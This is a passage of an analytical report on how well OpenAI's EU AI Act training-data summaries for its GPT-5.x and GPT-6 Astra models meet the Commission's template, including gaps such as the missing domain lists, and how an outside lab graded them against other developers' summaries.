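Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025) explains that a summary must cover the data from all stages of training, and that a provider that keeps training a model on new data must update the summary at least every six months. OpenAI wrote the GPT-6 Astra summary before it finished GPT-6.2 Astra, so the summary could not describe any data OpenAI collected in between. The summary also lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data. If OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to generate data for GPT-6.2 Astra, that list is out of date.

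Six months after GPT-6 Astra's release is early March 2027, so the lack of an update in December 2026 is not in itself a breach. OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by naming the later releases in the template's "Versioned model name(s)" field, which has room for more than one. When OpenAI revised the GPT-5.5 summary on 29 July, it had already announced Sol and Terra, but it entered only "GPT-5.5".

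## Checking what the summaries say against the template

OpenAI's summaries follow the template and fill in almost every field, so the main issue is whether the answers are detailed enough. In its notice on the template, the European Commission calls the required information a "common minimal baseline". It expects the summaries to help rightsholders, people whose personal data a company has collected, businesses that build on a model, researchers and consumers. OpenAI does well on fields that need only a tick or a date, but less well on those that need names or descriptions.

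### What changes from one model to the next

OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ little from its summary for GPT-5.2. The table lists the main differences in their training data disclosures.

| Field | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
| Latest date given for data | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
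| Period of crawling | About 2018 to August 2025 | About 2018 to December 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Models named as sources of synthetic data | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |

Almost everything else in the summaries is the same, word for word, so readers can learn very little from them about how the models' training differed. The repetition is not necessarily wrong, since a company can reuse much of its data from one model to the next.

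In every summary, OpenAI ticks the highest of three size bands for text (more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words), images (more than a billion) and audio (more than a million hours). These bands have no upper limit, so OpenAI would tick the same box for 11 trillion tokens as for 100 trillion. Its answers are adequate because the Commission deliberately made the ranges this broad. The only visible change in the amount of data is the rise in video after GPT-5.2, and the real increase could be very small or very large.

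OpenAI is vaguer about when it stopped collecting data. For GPT-5.2, it refers to "some data collected no later than August 2025". Read literally, this leaves open whether it collected other data afterwards. OpenAI also does not answer the Commission's question about whether it continues to train the model on new data after that date.

### Datasets, partners and users

The template requires companies to name and link to each large public dataset they used. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of one type, such as text or images, that the company used. OpenAI names only Common Crawl and gives no link. Common Crawl releases its archive in dated versions, as AI Accountability Lab points out, so outsiders need to know which versions OpenAI used before they can look up the pages.

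OpenAI also ticks images, audio and video for its public datasets but names no datasets of these types. If every public image dataset was at or below the 3% threshold, OpenAI must have used at least 34 of them, because 33 datasets of 3% each add up to only 99%. The same is true of audio and of video. OpenAI may have used that many small datasets of each type, but it more likely left out at least one large one, because public datasets vary greatly in size.

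The template has a yes-or-no question about commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders. OpenAI added a third box, "Other", and ticked that. It explained that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content, or access to non-public material such as archives. It then ticked text, images, video and audio in a follow-up question meant only for companies that answered yes.

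OpenAI gains little secrecy by not answering with a plain yes, because the Commission does not ask companies to name their licensors. It may be acting out of legal caution. OpenAI says it does not pursue partnerships "solely for access to publicly available data", and a plain yes might suggest that it thinks it needs a licence for such data.

OpenAI's answer on other private datasets falls short more clearly. A company can withhold the names of datasets that are not publicly known, but it should describe their content, including the languages and whether they include personal or copyrighted material. OpenAI says only that it obtains the data lawfully and that the data spans "a diverse set of domains and contexts".

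OpenAI's answers on user data are easy to misread. It says it did not train on interactions with "the AI model" but did train on interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. People use ChatGPT to talk to OpenAI's models, so someone who reads only the first answer could wrongly conclude that OpenAI does not train on conversations. The first answer is defensible if "the AI model" means only the model in the summary, which the public could not use before its release. However, OpenAI applies the same disclosures to later releases of that model, which it could train on conversations with the first release.

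For synthetic data, which other AI models generate, the Commission asks for the name of each model and a link to its summary if there is one. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has no such links, although the GPT-5.5 summary was already online. OpenAI also used specialised internal and third-party models, and describes their purpose but not their training data. The Commission wants a general description of that data where rightsholders need it, partly to stop companies from getting round the other fields. Otherwise, a company could train an unreleased model on pirated books, have it generate text, and report only the synthetic text.

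OpenAI's measures against illegal content "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal material. The template requires only a general description, so a short answer is enough. But because of the word "may", readers cannot tell which of these OpenAI used.

### The missing list of websites

The most serious gap is that OpenAI does not name any of the domains it crawled for any of the three models. The Commission asks companies to list "the top 10 % of all domain names", ranked by how much content they scraped from each. OpenAI instead lists kinds of site, such as research and patent repositories, government resources, document-sharing services and regional portals. A newspaper or a photographer cannot tell from this whether OpenAI crawled their site.

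Whether OpenAI has breached the Act here depends on how one reads the template. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of the 10% requirement was unclear when the Commission released it.

On a strict reading, a company must provide an actual list of domains. The template's instructions call for one and suggest a downloadable file, which makes sense because a company that crawled 10 million domains would have to name a million. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, and they would not need this concession if a general description were enough. A separate field already covers the types of website, so OpenAI has in effect answered that question twice.

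On a looser reading, a prose description is enough. The field's title refers to a "summary" of the most relevant domain names, and the Commission's notice twice uses the phrase "summarised narrative form", which it links to protecting trade secrets. The Act's recitals also state that the summary should not be "technically detailed".

The strict reading is more convincing. Even where the notice mentions a narrative form, it refers to a summary of domain names, and a footnote points back to the list. The Commission also recommends that companies tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from domains "not listed in the Summary", which implies that the summary lists some. OpenAI does not mention offering this voluntary service. Still, the wording is ambiguous enough that OpenAI has an argument, and only the courts can settle the question.

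Other providers have also omitted these details. In August 2026 the lab had found 39 summaries and reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Some may have named them since. The lab now gives Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models and Adobe's Firefly full marks for the usefulness of this section, which would be hard to get without a list of sites.

### Data older than the crawler

The dates OpenAI gives for its crawling do not fit the crawler it names. All three summaries name only GPTBot, which OpenAI first announced in August 2023. Yet OpenAI dates the crawled data for GPT-5.5 from about 2018, and the data for GPT-6 Astra from March 2013, before OpenAI was founded in December 2015.

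The 2018 date probably means OpenAI used other crawlers or scraping tools before GPTBot. It was certainly scraping the web by then, since it trained its 2019 model, GPT-2, on text from millions of web pages. Providers are supposed to name their crawlers in the template, so if OpenAI still uses data from earlier ones, it should have named them.

For 2013, OpenAI must have obtained the data from someone else or interpreted the field differently. The data may come from Common Crawl. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Apertus, an open model that relies heavily on datasets derived from Common Crawl, also refers to crawls going back to 2013. But the template expressly excludes Common Crawl from the crawling section because it belongs with the public datasets. OpenAI could also have acquired an older archive, or it could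 be giving the dates when pages first appeared online. It could have explained this in the comments box, but it wrote "N/A" there.

The mismatch affects website owners because they could not have blocked GPTBot by name before they knew it existed.

### How outside reviewers graded the summaries

AI Accountability Lab collects and grades the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which divides the template into 242 questions, such as whether the company links to each dataset it names. An evaluator scores each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights the score by the question's importance, then a colleague checks the result.

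The questions produce two percentages, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines accessibility and comprehension, and is meant to show whether people could act on the information, for example to enforce a copyright.

The AI Accountability Lab gave GPT-5.5's summary 67.59% for transparency, a C+, and 47.52% for usefulness, a D+. On the scale in the lab's *Methodology*, C+ means "adequate" and D+ means "inadequate". The lab reviewed the summary before OpenAI revised it in late July, but the main faults it found remain. It gave the summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra almost the same scores.

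The lowest usefulness score, 7.69% for the section on public datasets, looks worse than it is, because a link to Common Crawl could raise it to 59%. Under the lab's weights, the section scored 3 points out of 39. OpenAI lost 20 points for not linking to its datasets and 16 because the lab found its descriptions too hard for a non-expert.

A bigger problem is the section on crawled data, which scored 24.1% for usefulness, mainly because it lacks a proper list of domains. That list is worth 50 of the section's 83 points, and OpenAI would have scored 84% with one.

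The method has several limits:

- The evaluators assume that a company's answers are correct unless the summary contradicts itself, so a good score does not show that the answers are true. The lab's points for GPT-5.5 imply full marks for naming every crawler, despite the problem with the dates.
- They chose the weights themselves and had not tested the method with rightsholders, the AI Office or other users.
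- They count optional fields as compulsory. This seems to have cost OpenAI little, because the scores for crawled data imply that the lab ignored the comments box OpenAI left unused.
- Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, funded the work and employs Gahntz. According to Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, Gahntz also co-wrote the policy brief for an earlier template proposal from Mozilla and Open Future. The evaluators may therefore expect more detail than the Commission does.

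### OpenAI compared with other developers

OpenAI's scores are close to those of its main competitors. The table shows percentages from AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, with the transparency score first and the usefulness score second.

| Model | Developer | Overall | Public datasets | Crawled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 66 / 47 | 46 / 7 | 73 / 24 |
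| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 60 / 53 | 6 / 0 | 61 / 39 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 58 / 49 | 41 / 44 | 69 / 24 |
| Apertus v1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | 86 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 |

OpenAI scores highest of the three large companies on transparency and lowest on usefulness. The lab also criticises Google for covering broad families of models with a single document, whereas Anthropic publishes separate summaries that often show important differences between its models.

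The Apertus summary discloses much more than OpenAI's. The Swiss National AI Institute ticks the same band for text as OpenAI but adds the actual amount, 17 trillion tokens. It names 18 large public datasets, six each for text, audio and images, with a link and licence for each. They include one of speech from the European Parliament and one of medical images. The developers also say that if a website had opted out by January 2025, they removed its pages from older crawls too.

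The comparison is not entirely fair to OpenAI, because Apertus is an open project whose developers want others to be able to reproduce its training data, so they lose little by naming their sources. The first version of Apertus scored 92.9% and 97.14%, but AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026) shows full marks for private, crawled and user data, where most of the questions did not apply.

The scores can also change sharply. For version 1.5, the Swiss developers ticked "yes" for crawlers and gave no details. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) records 54.24% for transparency and 60.99% for usefulness in August, largely because of that section. Both scores have since risen by more than 30 points. The lab gave full marks to the synthetic data section, where the developers had also ticked "yes" without giving details, which looks like an oversight. Differences of a few points between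 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic therefore mean little.

### Trade secrets and the limits of the template

The template does not require the exact mix of data or a list of individual works, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details of their training data private. A competitor that knew exactly which sources OpenAI used, and in what proportions, could copy its approach.

The European Commission says it already took trade secrets into account when it decided how much detail each field needs. A company therefore can't easily cite secrecy as a reason to omit something the template expressly requires, such as a link to a public dataset. Secrecy is a better argument for withholding the list of domains, because the notice is ambiguous about what companies must provide.

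A low grade from the lab is not a legal finding either. The lab says low-quality summaries are likely to fall short of the Act, but the Act only requires a summary to be "sufficiently detailed" and sets no minimum score. The AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly, request corrections and seek a fine, but it will not check whether the company trained on a particular book or photograph.

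The Commission is responsible for some of the vagueness. Open Future, which had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, complained that the Commission "watered down" the level of detail and settled for broad ranges. Even a summary that followed the template fully would not give the public those figures. But OpenAI is responsible for the missing links, descriptions and domain names.

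Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January 2026 that they were working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. On 7 August, Euractiv covered the AI Accountability Lab's findings under the headline "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures". The lab, citing Euractiv, says the AI Office is investigating whether companies' summaries comply. It is not publicly known whether the investigation covers OpenAI's.
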